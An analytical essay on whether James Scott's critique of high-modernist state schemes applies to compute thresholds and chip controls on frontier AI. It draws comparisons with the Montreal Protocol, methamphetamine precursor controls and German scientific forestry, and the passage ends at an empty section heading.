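# Does James Scott's Critique of Grand State Schemes Apply to Controls on AI Technology?

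## Scott's argument and the idea of controlling AI through its technology

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James C. Scott tried to explain why so many ambitious state schemes to improve human life ended badly, including Soviet collective farms, forced villages in Tanzania and planned cities such as Brasília. Some governments and researchers now hope to restrain artificial intelligence by controlling a technical input, above all the specialised chips that companies use to train the most capable systems. Such a scheme may escape Scott's critique because it targets hardware rather than a way of life, but its side effects could still reorder economies, research communities and states.

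### Four terms

Scott first set out to study why states always seem hostile to people who move around, such as nomads and hill farmers. He came to see settling these people as one case of a wider project he called legibility, which means arranging people, land or things so that a central authority can see, count and manage them.

Scott's smallest example is a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, which works for both because each town names the road for where it leads. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, which would confuse an ambulance dispatcher, so the road is Route 77 on state maps. Scott used this example, in which the official name might save a life, in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the web magazine Cato Unbound.

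A state simplification is a picture of reality that records only the features that interest officials. Scott compared it to an abridged map, except that a state can use its power to remake the territory to match. The French tax on doors and windows shows how this can happen unintentionally. Its inventor, in the 1790s, needed a quick measure of a house's size, and an assessor could count the openings from outside. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible. France kept the tax until 1917, and by Scott's account the harm to rural health lasted more than a century.

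Scott used the term "high modernism" for an uncritical faith that experts can comprehensively redesign society and nature on scientific lines. For example, one of the architect Le Corbusier's plans would have put factory workers and their families in barracks along the main transport arteries. This was an efficient answer to a transport problem, but it ignored nearly everything else people do in a town. Scott distinguished high modernism from scientific practice, which is sceptical. In the book's third chapter, *Authoritarian High Modernism*, he traced high modernism across the political spectrum. His examples include Walther Rathenau, the industrialist who organised Germany's raw materials in the First World War, and Lenin, who drew on Rathenau's work. High modernists tend to see politics as an obstruction because they believe a scientifically correct answer leaves nothing to negotiate.

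Scott uses mētis, a Greek word for the cunning of Odysseus, to mean practical knowledge that comes only from experience. According to legend, Squanto advised European settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Under this rule, the planting date varies with altitude, latitude and the year's weather, while a date in a printed almanac is fixed. Scott avoided phrases like "folk wisdom" because he did not want to confine such knowledge to traditional peoples, and he thought it just as present on a factory floor or in a research laboratory.

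### When schemes become disasters

In the book, Scott gives two explanations of failure, which answer different questions. One is about catastrophes such as the famines and mass displacements that followed collectivization in Russia, the Great Leap Forward in China and forced resettlement in Ethiopia. Scott held that a full disaster requires four conditions to occur together.

1. The administrative ordering of nature and society, by means of state simplifications. This provides the capacity for large-scale social engineering.
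2. A high-modernist ideology, which provides the desire.
3. An authoritarian state, willing and able to use its full coercive power, which provides the determination to act on that desire.
4. A civil society too weak to resist, which provides a levelled social terrain on which to build.

He was careful to say how little the first two do alone. Administrative ordering is an ordinary tool of government, as necessary to welfare and citizenship as it is useful to a despot. High-modernist plans, where their makers had to bargain with organised citizens, could even spur reform. The mixture becomes potentially lethal only with the third condition, and Scott thought war, revolution and depression its most fertile soil, because emergencies bring emergency powers and discredit whatever regime came before. (The third chapter has a list of three, since Scott there treats administrative ordering and high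 modernism as a single element. Nothing much turns on the count.)

The same chapter describes three barriers to high modernism in liberal democracies. The first is a private sphere that the state may not legitimately enter, and the second is an economy that liberal thinkers regard as too complex for officials to manage in detail. The third, and in Scott's view by far the most important, is working representative institutions. He draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that publicity and organised opposition have prevented famines in open societies because rulers who face elections and a free press have reason to act before people starve. The same institutions restrain harsh schemes, since the people who suffer under them can vote.

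*A review of seeing like a state in six tweets*, a post on the Progress Forum, argues that Scott's four conditions are not the same kind of thing. It compares listing them side by side to attributing a wildfire to undergrowth, a dry season, strong winds and an arsonist, when the arsonist plainly deserves most of the blame. On this reading, the book should have been primarily a critique of authoritarianism. Scott's text partly supports this, since he too singles out the authoritarian state as what makes the combination dangerous. If the critic is right, Scott's explanation mostly doesn't apply to a restriction on chips that an elected legislature passes and can repeal, whatever else may be wrong with the restriction.

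### Why schemes fail at their own aims

Coercive power explains how a bad plan gets carried out, but Scott argues that the plan is bad because it leaves out practical knowledge. A plan for a farm, city or factory is a fairly short set of rules, but the real place also depends on habits, improvisations, favours and unwritten skills. The plan relies on these informal practices but cannot create or maintain them. When planners ignore or suppress them, the scheme fails the people it was meant to help and eventually the planners too.

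Scott's best illustration is the work-to-rule strike. Workers who want to halt production without walking out do exactly what the regulations and their job descriptions require, and nothing else. Work then slows drastically. If the rules fully described the job, following them exactly would produce normal output, so they must leave out something essential. During a long dispute at Caterpillar, the American maker of heavy equipment, workers went back to the procedures that the company's engineers had specified, knowing that these were slower than the ones they had worked out on the job.

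Scott found the same dependence in a study of two East German factories before 1989. Both had to meet production quotas with old machines, poor raw materials and too few spare parts, and both relied on two employees of modest rank. One improvised repairs and disguised flaws in the product. The other drove around the country in a small car full of soap powder, cosmetics and good wine, bartering for parts that official channels could not deliver in time. The factories would not have survived without these two roles, neither of which appeared in the official organisation chart.

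Caterpillar is a private firm in a democracy, so this explanation can apply without a dictator or a civil society too weak to resist. It predicts disappointment, workarounds and evasion, whereas the four conditions predict mass suffering. A scheme could therefore avoid the kind of disaster Scott feared most and still fail for the reason he thought most general.

Russell Hardin, a political scientist who reviewed the book in 2001, concluded that collective farms failed for lack of incentives, not because planners ignored what peasants knew. The work-to-rule case does not settle whether he is right, because the strikers have both the knowledge and a motive for withholding it. If traders smuggle chips because it is profitable, then by Hardin's reasoning, better local knowledge alone would not make the controls work.

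Scott also made an argument about time that does not depend on either view of the peasants. Planners may guess the immediate consequences of a large move with some confidence, but nobody can calculate the consequences of those consequences, or how they will interact. The planners' model leaves out wars, droughts, prices and revolts. A larger first step is also harder to correct.

### What Scott did not claim

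Scott said he objected to planning that shuts out local knowledge altogether, not to all bureaucratic planning or high-modernist ideology. He also denied that the book was an anarchist case against the state, which he saw as the basis of people's freedoms as well as their unfreedoms. The simplifications that let officials tax and conscript more efficiently also made public-health measures and relief for the poor possible. He thought that when an intervention involves neither a utopian plan nor authoritarian contempt for the people under it, one has to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks case by case.

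Scott also warned against romanticising local knowledge. Practical knowledge is often inseparable from domination, monopoly and exclusion, and he claimed only that formal schemes cannot work without some practical knowledge. He did not argue for unfettered markets either. He wrote that large-scale capitalism simplifies and standardises as much as any state does, except that for capitalists the simplification must be profitable.

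Scott advised planners to take small steps, prefer interventions that are easy to undo, expect surprises, and assume that people who join a project later will find ways to improve it. In a footnote, he allowed an exception to the rule about reversibility if catastrophe seemed imminent and quick decisions were essential. People who want to stop the development of advanced AI tend to believe that the present situation is close to that. Scott's book has no bearing on whether they are right, but his rules leave room for drastic action if they are.

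### Frontier AI, compute and chokepoints

The systems that worry such people are called frontier AI, a term without an agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* lists several uses of it. Some writers apply it to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and others to models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Governments have used a legal threshold of training computation. Sceptics call the term hype that draws attention away from present harms towards hypothetical ones. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also defines it by capability, without a fixed threshold, since the frontier moves as the technology does. The term is most useful in its plainest sense, the most capable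 general-purpose AI models at a given time.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. They measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Chips are physical objects, so a government can find, count and withhold them much more easily than data, algorithms or finished models, which are easy to copy and share.

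A technical chokepoint is an input that a technology needs and few suppliers can provide, so whoever controls it can restrict the technology. Sastry and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a few actors dominate the design of AI chips, their fabrication, and the extreme ultraviolet lithography that prints circuits onto silicon. They favour using this concentration to govern AI, but warn that careless controls could damage privacy, harm economies and concentrate power, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

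Four kinds of measure act on AI through this input, and they differ greatly in severity:

- Chip export controls restrict the sale of advanced computing hardware to competing countries, and governments already impose them.
- Reporting duties begin above a compute threshold, an amount of training compute that triggers legal obligations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known figures: 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk, and 10²⁶ FLOP, the level for reporting in US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in 2025.
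- A negotiated halt to frontier training would rest on a treaty, such as the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which an international authority would monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP and states would prohibit the further training of existing models above 10²³.
- A unilateral act that disables the world's AI chips is hypothetical: one government or group would destroy or switch off the hardware everywhere without asking anyone's consent.

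*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay from Dean Ball's AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, already applies Scott's idea of legibility to the compute threshold. Ball argues that generative AI surprised American officials, who chose a number to help them see it, much as officials in revolutionary France replaced a tangle of local measures with the kilogram. He objects to the threshold because compute is a cost that developers already want to reduce, and a legal duty above a certain amount gives them another reason to economise. He does not object to legibility itself. He expects that models below the threshold will soon do what only models above it could do before.

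*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, judges thresholds more favorably, calling them imperfect but among the best tools currently available for identifying potentially high-risk models for further scrutiny. The two assessments are compatible, since a measure can be the best available and still become less useful over time. Ball worries that developers will respond to the compute count as French peasants responded to the window tax, by changing what officials chose to measure, a concern that has nothing to do with dictators or famines.

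## The argument that technical controls are exempt

Ball's essay treats the compute threshold as a fair target for Scott's ideas. A supporter of chip controls could reply that Scott wrote about something else. The schemes in his book redesigned farms, cities and villages with people inside them, whereas an export rule on chips only stops a shipment. Written out, this reply is an argument in three steps, which can be called the exemption argument:

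1. Scott's critique explains the failure of schemes that redesign how people live and work.
2. A chokepoint measure changes only access to a technical input.
3. So his explanation does not reach a chokepoint measure.

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow, because Scott's critique could explain why redesigned villages fail and also apply to other schemes. To rule this out, Step 1 would have to be that his critique explains the failure of schemes like these villages and of no others. That is open to doubt, since his book begins with a scheme to manage a forest.

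There is still a decent reason to believe that technical controls are exempt. In Scott's account, a plan fails because it leaves out knowledge needed to make something work, such as how to grow grain on a collective farm. A restriction on chips only has to stop something from working, which takes much less knowledge. Someone could stop a farm by withholding its seed without knowing anything about its soil.

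But the people a restriction targets have practical knowledge too, and a ban creates work for people like the East German factory's barterer. So the gap between formal plans and practical skill remains when a state forbids things instead of building them, though it may matter less.

Step 2 depends on the word "only" and assumes that access to a thing can change while people's lives stay much the same, which is sometimes false. The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, in force from 1920 to 1933, banned the manufacture, sale and transport of intoxicating liquor, but not drinking. Its supporters wanted to use this control on supply to close the saloons and change how working men spent their evenings and wages. A supporter of chip controls can answer that hardly anyone's daily life depends on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a good answer, but it relies on a fact about frontier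 AI and would not exempt technical controls in general.

### What "applies" could mean

People who say that Scott's critique applies to a scheme could mean three things of very different strength:

- **A prediction of disaster.** The scheme will cause suffering on the scale of collectivization. This needs all four of Scott's conditions.
- **A prediction of failure.** The scheme will miss its own aim, because it ignores the practical knowledge on which the result depends.
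- **A warning of unseen costs.** The scheme may well achieve its aim, but it will also do harm that the planners' picture of the world leaves out.

The exemption argument has almost nothing to do against the prediction of disaster, because a restriction that an elected legislature can repeal already escapes it, whatever the target. (Disabling the world's AI chips without anyone's consent is a harder case, because the people it affected could neither vote on it nor repeal it.)

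The prediction that controls will fail doesn't decide whether Scott's critique applies to them. A control can fail for reasons that Scott did not stress, such as the incentives that Hardin thought had ruined the collective farms. A scheme can also succeed and still be an example of what he criticized. The French tax on doors and windows presumably raised money, but it also did harm that no assessor was counting.

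So the exemption argument has to defeat the warning of unseen costs. If a chip control slows AI as intended but also reshapes industries and laboratories, a critic can cite Scott without predicting famine or failure. Somebody could object that this warning applies to every policy and is hardly Scott's own. That may be right, but it is a different defence, since it would work equally well for a policy with no technical target. The exemption argument's answer to the warning depends on the word "only" in step 2. If a control changes nothing except access to an input, it has no other effects that could bring unseen costs.

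### Weinberg's technological fix

The idea that it is easier to act on technology than on people is much older than the debate about AI. Its best-known advocate was Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that a social problem exists because many people, acting individually, behave in a socially unacceptable way. Solving it requires persuading many people to behave differently, and people don't like giving up a present advantage for a distant common one. A technological problem involves far fewer individual decisions. Weinberg wrote that once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was a relatively simple task.

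He therefore asked how many social problems engineers could get around with what he called Quick Technological Fixes. A fix would either remove the problem without changing people's attitudes or make it easier to solve. For example, a woman has to be motivated only once to use an intra-uterine device, rather than every day as with the contraceptive pill. Engineers can desalinate seawater for California instead of asking people to use less water or stay in the Midwest. If people insist on driving drunk, manufacturers can build cars that protect them in a crash.

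Weinberg's reasoning about the number of decisions applies well to chips. A government that wants to slow frontier AI through hardware has to deal with the few firms that Sastry and colleagues found at each stage of the supply chain, while slowing it by persuasion would mean convincing a great many researchers, investors, customers and officials in rival countries.

However, the fixes Weinberg liked best give people what they already want, and chip controls do not. The Californian keeps the green lawn and the driver keeps the car, so neither has any reason to resist. A chip control also leaves motives unchanged, as Weinberg hoped a fix would, but it withholds something developers want, so they have a reason to resist it. His closest case to a chip control is the hydrogen bomb, which he thought was the nearest thing to a fix for war because it frightened rulers without requiring them to change.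 He also offered it as perhaps the best example of a fix that might not last.

Despite his reputation, Weinberg conceded a lot about the limits of technological fixes. He wrote that technological solutions to social problems tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold for a time and can then break down, and that they tend to replace one social problem with another. He accepted that putting a fix into effect takes social action. He concluded that technology would never replace social engineering but could give the social engineer more options and, perhaps most of all, buy time. Many supporters of a pause in AI want roughly that from controls on hardware, so they can rely on his modest claims alone. His confident predictions are less helpful to them. He had little doubt that huge nuclear desalting plants would be built on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and they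 were not.

Johnston's history of the idea, *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (2018), attributes the unevenness partly to Weinberg's audiences. He was cautious when he wrote for social scientists and optimistic when he spoke to engineering graduates. Johnston also reports the objections of the philosopher Arne Naess, who thought that enthusiasm for fixes gave priority to current ways of life and economic interests. Naess argued that people who rely on fixes have hidden assumptions about what is reasonable, which lead them to frame the problem narrowly and underestimate both its scale and the solution's side effects. His argument is close to Scott's complaint about state simplifications, and it applies to Weinberg's fixes even though they involve no dictator or model village.

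### Popper and the prohibition that prescribes nothing

A more political version of the case for exemption draws on the philosopher Karl Popper. His book *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) contrasts two kinds of social engineering. He regarded the book as part of his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. The utopian engineer starts with a blueprint of the ideal society and tries to rebuild all of society to match it. The piecemeal engineer looks for the most urgent evil, tries to reduce it, watches what happens and makes corrections. Popper thought that people can agree much more easily that something is an evil than on what a good society looks like. Ezeugwu (2020), who asked whether the piecemeal method could work in Nigeria's government, lists among its advantages that it relieves suffering and uses the available resources to meet only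 very urgent needs.

By this standard, a chokepoint measure seems harmless. It restricts one input to address one specific danger, and nobody has to agree on an ideal society first.

A prohibition also does not prescribe a new way of life, which I think is the strongest point in favour of the exemption argument.

The planners Scott criticises, such as the Tanzanian officials who told villagers where to live, shut out local knowledge. A ban on one input leaves people and firms free to do anything else, so they can still use most of what they know to adapt. But somebody has to enforce the ban, and enforcement can itself prescribe a good deal, including licences, records, inspections and proofs of identity. How much it prescribes varies widely from one control to another.

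Popper's work also poses a problem for the exemption argument. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he wrote that piecemeal and Utopian engineers differ in practice less in the scale of what they attempt than in their caution and readiness for surprises. A narrow target therefore doesn't make a measure piecemeal. A government that abruptly cut off chips, with no plan for noticing or correcting mistakes, would fail Popper's test even if it restricted nothing else.

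The other difficulty comes from Popper's argument that we cannot predict the course of history, because it depends partly on knowledge that nobody has yet discovered. He aimed this at Plato, Hegel and Marx, but it also bears on chokepoints. An input is a chokepoint only until someone finds a way to do without it. Anyone who relies on one is therefore betting that others will not find a way, and the restriction gives them a reason to look.

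### A control that worked: the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift into the stratosphere, release chlorine and destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers were using CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans, insulating foam and solvents for cleaning circuit boards. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

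The treaty regulated the companies that made the chemicals, so officials did not have to inspect the homes of the hundreds of millions of people who owned refrigerators. Five firms made all the CFCs produced in the United States, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply.

The 1987 text covered five CFCs and three halons, which are gases used to fight fires. It froze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels and required governments to halve them by the end of the 1990s. Governments tightened the schedule as evidence showed worse damage to the ozone layer. In 1990 they agreed to end CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a common fund helped them pay for the change. This method fits Popper's approach because it began with a limited step and left room for later ones.

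Substitutes made this bearable. Chemical companies offered hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still contain chlorine but destroy much less ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain none. Other users changed their methods, and some electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. The treaty was harder on users who had no good substitute. California strawberry growers depended on methyl bromide to fumigate their soil, and the United States obtained exemptions for them for about a decade after the general deadline of 2005. Their case most resembles the ones Scott describes, because a remote authority was interfering in how people farm, but the negotiators gave way for a time, which the planners in his book seldom did.

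Countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol controls. The treaty's scientific panel estimated in 2022 that, under current policies, the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s. After 2012, scientists who sampled the air noticed that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, were rising when they should have been falling. They traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions dropped again within a few years. The scientists could discover the violation without searching every foam factory because the gas showed up in the atmosphere.

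The best-known side effect is the spread of HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Weight for weight, the most common one in refrigeration warms the planet more than a thousand times as much as carbon dioxide over a century. Chemists knew that HFCs trap heat, but the treaty ranked chemicals by how much ozone they destroyed, and HFCs scored zero. This scale is a state simplification in Scott's sense, and industry moved towards chemicals that scored well on it. The harm was still smaller than the one the treaty removed, because CFCs trap even more heat. In 2016 governments agreed in the Kigali Amendment to cut HFCs by more than 80 per cent by the late 2040s.

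In this case, the prediction of failure was wrong and the warning of unseen costs was partly right. The control also expanded from the original eight chemicals to nearly a hundred. But the additions were industrial chemicals too, and the control seldom had to reach the people who used them, apart from cases like the strawberry growers.

### A control that leaked: methamphetamine precursors

For a long time, American methamphetamine producers depended on one of two precursors, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, both common in cold and sinus medicines. Illegal laboratories couldn't easily make these because they require a complex, large-scale industrial process. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Steve Suo, put the factories for ephedrine powder in just four countries: Germany, the Czech Republic, India and China. Those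 factories look like an excellent chokepoint. Suo's reporting suggested that the United States could repeat its earlier successes by working with these suppliers. The Drug Enforcement Administration was spending $20 million a year on tracking the two chemicals, compared with $700 million on eradicating coca in South America.

The most dramatic of those successes came in 1995, after a new federal law ended an exemption for distributors of ephedrine products and allowed the DEA to revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May the agency shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors in use. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, treated the shutdown as something close to a natural experiment. Because the supply collapsed suddenly, on a known date and for a known reason, they could compare prices, purity, health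 and crime before and after it.

The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent and admissions for treatment by 35 per cent. Use of the drug among people arrested fell by 55 per cent. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

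Most of these effects did not last. The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had come close to their earlier levels within eighteen. The intervention still helped, since many people stayed out of hospital in the meantime, and a supporter of Weinberg could say that it gained time. But it gained less than two years, and only by removing about half the supply at once. Because the method relies on change over time, it gives little evidence of how long such an effect would persist when other things in the drug market are changing as well.

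In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013), the economists Carlos Dobkin, Nancy Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg used a better research design to study a more ordinary kind of enforcement. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted the sale of cold medicines that contain methamphetamine precursors. Because the states acted at different times, the economists could compare those that already had a law with those that did not yet have one. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent, and the economists estimated that domestic production fell by about a quarter. They found no increase in price after allowing for quality, no significant change in positive drug tests at workplaces or in hospitals, and no change in arrests. Evidently people were getting methamphetamine made elsewhere, and the DEA had evidence that imports from Mexico rose at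 about the same time. Having fewer laboratories is a gain in itself because they produce toxic waste, though it isn't the gain most legislators had in mind.

The earlier laws show how a control widens. In 1988 Congress regulated the two precursors as bulk powder but not in processed forms. A 1993 law added restrictions on over-the-counter ephedrine products such as tablets. In 1996 Congress tightened the rules on larger sales, except for blister packs, and in 2000 it lowered the threshold for those rules to 9 grams but kept the exception. Dobkin and colleagues report that each federal effort led producers to switch to sources that were still unregulated. By 2006 every American who bought certain cold remedies had to show identification, and shops had to keep the products out of reach and record buyers in a logbook.

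Officials made people who buy decongestants legible to the police by closing one gap in the control after another, though no one had set out to do so in 1988. Each step was reasonable if the control was to keep working. The burden fell on manufacturers, shopkeepers and honest customers, and the logbook of purchasers is a clear example of what Scott calls legibility.

*The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation among people injecting* describes two responses to the precursor controls. In rural parts of the United States, people turned to a small-scale method that is harder to detect but gives a poor yield of low quality. In Mexico, manufacturers adopted a process that starts from a different chemical and allows larger batches of higher purity. By 2010 that process accounted for most of the methamphetamine available in the United States. The number of seized samples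 rose by 75 per cent between 2014 and 2019. The controls can't be the only cause of this rise, since demand was changing too, but they evidently did not hold the supply down.

### Why the two controls differ

Both controls began with a short list of chemicals and a small number of producers, so concentration alone cannot explain why one held and the other leaked. Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society at Arizona State University, and the economist Richard Nelson of Columbia University offered a more useful test in *Nature* in December 2008. Their opinion piece asked why vaccines have done so much against disease while no technology has done anything comparable for teaching children to read. *Experts detail the 3 rules for technological fixes* (2008), a summary from Sarewitz's university, gives their answer as three rules:

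1. The technology must largely embody the cause-effect relationship that connects the problem to the solution. A vaccine deals with almost all the variables that matter for preventing the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by relatively unambiguous and uncontroversial criteria. This lets doctors, parents, schools, insurers and manufacturers coordinate without first settling their other disagreements.
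3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. The vaccine has been such a core for two centuries, and teaching has nothing like it.

Sarewitz and Nelson meant these rules as advice about where to invest in research, so using them to judge prohibitions goes beyond their intended purpose. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, who later gave the rules a formal treatment, recommend using them to screen technologies within a wider process of choice. The rules seem to work well enough as a screen here.

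Banning CFCs satisfied the rule about cause and effect because chlorine from these chemicals destroyed ozone, no matter who released them or why. Ephedrine had a much looser connection to the harm legislators cared about, which came from people using methamphetamine. Cutting off the supply of ephedrine left producers with other ways to make the drug.

The rule about clear criteria separates the cases less sharply. Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs and ozone in the air, and the results don't depend on politics. Dobkin and his colleagues could measure the effects of the precursor laws too, but different measures led to different conclusions. Under the state laws, the number of laboratories fell, but the number of positive hospital tests didn't change.

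The third rule gives a slightly perverse result when applied to both cases. The ozone treaty had a standardised core to build on, since the refrigerator stayed the same kind of machine and needed a different fluid. The drug market also had a core that people could improve, the manufacture of methamphetamine, but the traffickers improved it. Research and ingenuity helped the ozone ban but worked against the drug ban.

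The underlying difference was what buyers wanted. People bought refrigerators to keep food cold, and a different gas could do that without putting chlorine in the stratosphere, so the control on refrigerants could satisfy them. Methamphetamine buyers wanted the drug itself, and the harm was almost inseparable from it, so the control on that market could only frustrate them.

### When a technical control stays narrow

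Two cases are not a sample, and other differences between them matter, such as the illegality of one of the products. Still, they suggest four conditions under which a control can remain effective without spreading to more objects and people:

1. **Users have a permitted substitute.** They can get what they wanted from the input in some other way, so few of them have a reason to evade the control.
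2. **The forbidden result has no other route.** If producers can reach it from a different starting point, officials must either follow them there or accept that the control has failed.
3. **The producers are few and can live with the rule.** Officials can then enforce it at the factory and leave the customer alone. DuPont could sell the replacements for CFCs, whereas an illegal laboratory had no lawful version of its business to move into.
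4. **Officials can detect violations without watching the users.** Air samples did this for CFCs. Pharmacists' logbooks are what a state resorts to when nothing of the kind exists.

The Montreal Protocol met all four conditions fairly well. The precursor controls met only part of the third, because legal production was concentrated but diversion happened further down the supply chain. A control that falls short of these conditions will not necessarily fail, but officials will have to choose, as Congress did after 1988, between extending it and letting it decay.

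For AI, much depends on what a control is meant to prevent. If governments wanted to prevent a particular misuse, such as help with making a biological weapon, developers could presumably give most customers what they want without it, much as refrigerator makers could still make good refrigerators without CFCs. But supporters of a halt to frontier training fear the more capable models that developers are trying to make, and less capable models are a poor substitute for those. In this respect a halt resembles the control on methamphetamine precursors more than the one on CFCs, although advanced chips are far harder to make than either kind of chemical.

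## Scott's own technical cases: forests, crops and electricity

The exemption argument depends on the claim that Scott's critique explains only schemes that redesign how people live and work. Many readers have taken *Seeing Like a State* (Scott 1998) that way. The economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, described its subject as the harm that centrally planned social-engineering projects did in the twentieth century. But Scott began the book with a scheme to grow timber and later gave a long chapter to crop science. He wrote in the introduction that radically simplified designs for society seem to run the same risks as radically simplified designs for nature.

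So the claim about scope is wrong as an account of Scott's book. It could still be true of real schemes if his technical cases are weak, or if they went wrong only because planners were also reorganising people.

### A forest planted to fit the tables

Officials in Prussia and Saxony developed scientific forestry between about 1765 and 1800. They feared a shortage of wood, which would cut the crown's income and drive peasants to steal fuel. Scott, who admits to exaggerating slightly, reduces the crown's interest in its forests to one number, the revenue it could draw from timber each year. Villagers had many other uses for the same trees, which did not appear in the crown's accounts. They fed the leaves to cattle, ate the fruit, made fences and bedding from the branches, and used the bark for tanning and medicine.

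Foresters had long divided a wood into as many plots as there were years in the growth cycle and felled one plot a year. This worked badly because the most valuable trees were unevenly distributed and the maps were poor. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann counted the trees instead. His assistants walked abreast through a surveyed sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and put the matching nail into each trunk. He then subtracted the leftover nails of each colour from the number they had started with to get the number of trees of each size. Mathematicians then calculated the saleable wood in a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, by treating it as a cone, and checked their results against real trees. With the resulting tables and a few field tests, a forester could estimate the yield of a whole forest.

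The foresters, who until then had only measured forests, began to plant ones that matched their tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Inexperienced crews could now work from written rules, and merchants got logs of uniform size. Foresters favoured the Norway spruce, which is hardy and grows fast. They had first planted it to revive overused mixed woods, but it was so profitable that few of them went back to mixed planting.

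A rotation, from planting to felling, could take eighty years. Scott calls the first rotation a "resounding success". It reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply and raised the return on the land. Forestry schools in France and the United States taught the German method, and the British hired a German, Dietrich Brandes, to manage the forests of India and Burma.

The second rotation did worse. Richard Plochmann, a German forester whom Scott quotes, put the loss of production at 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Spruce has shallow roots, but the first generation could follow the deep channels left by the old hardwoods and feed on their rich humus. By the second generation the soil had compacted. Fallen needles rotted slowly and produced acids that leached the soil. Trees of one age and species also fell together in storms and fed specialised pests. Foresters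 put up nesting boxes for the missing birds and had schoolchildren tend ant colonies, but they went on planting spruce.

Plochmann's figure compares later spruce with earlier spruce, so it does not show that a mixed forest would have produced more timber over the same two centuries. The woods the spruce replaced were already in poor condition. Scott also connects the decline with *Waldsterben* ("forest death"), a word that became common in the 1980s, when Germans mostly blamed air pollution for it. The case is fairly good evidence that the planners' number left out real damage, but weaker evidence that planting spruce was a mistake in terms of timber.

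More recent damage supports Scott's point about fragility. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022), a repost of Gabriel Popkin's reporting for *Science*, describes a huge dieback that climate change set off in German forests. In 2002, Friederike and Jörg von Beyme bought nearly 500 hectares in eastern Germany, with neat rows of Norway spruce that they meant to sell. One hillside was still green and shady some fifteen years later, but within about four more years it was a sunburnt slope of brambles. Scott's account of the second rotation doesn't include climate change, but he did argue that a single species withstands disease and bad weather less well than a mixture.

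The von Beymes' loss also counts against a popular way of limiting the critique, which is to apply it only to authoritarian rule. Understanding Society's *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) reads Scott as fundamentally anti-authoritarian and not anti-scientific. That reading fits his catastrophes, but it doesn't explain what happened to the spruce, because needles rot slowly under any form of government and private owners can lose a uniform forest as easily as a king can.

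### What happened to the villagers

Scott judged the new forest a disaster for the peasants because they lost the grazing, food, raw materials and medicines that the old one had provided. Officials changed the peasants' lives by rearranging a forest they depended on, though foresters had not set out to change how they lived, and nobody moved them into model villages or told them what to grow. The peasants responded by grazing animals and gathering firewood anyway, in forests too large to police.

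Forestry is the most awkward case for the exemption argument, because the target was trees and the harm to people was a side effect. Critics expect chip controls to harm people in the same way. The controls may still do less harm, since hardly anyone depends on frontier AI the way the villagers depended on the forest.

Side effects can also reach people who never go near the forests. After the Second World War, Japan replanted many of its plundered forests with a single fast-growing species of cedar. The trees have caused soil erosion and landslides, but people in the cities know them mainly for the pollen that sets off their allergies every year. Disputes over damaged forests can become political as well. Thalhammer, who studied bark beetle outbreaks in places such as Upper Austria, describes the outbreaks as a pretext for struggles over whose plans for the forest should prevail.

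### Corn, mosquitoes and the average field

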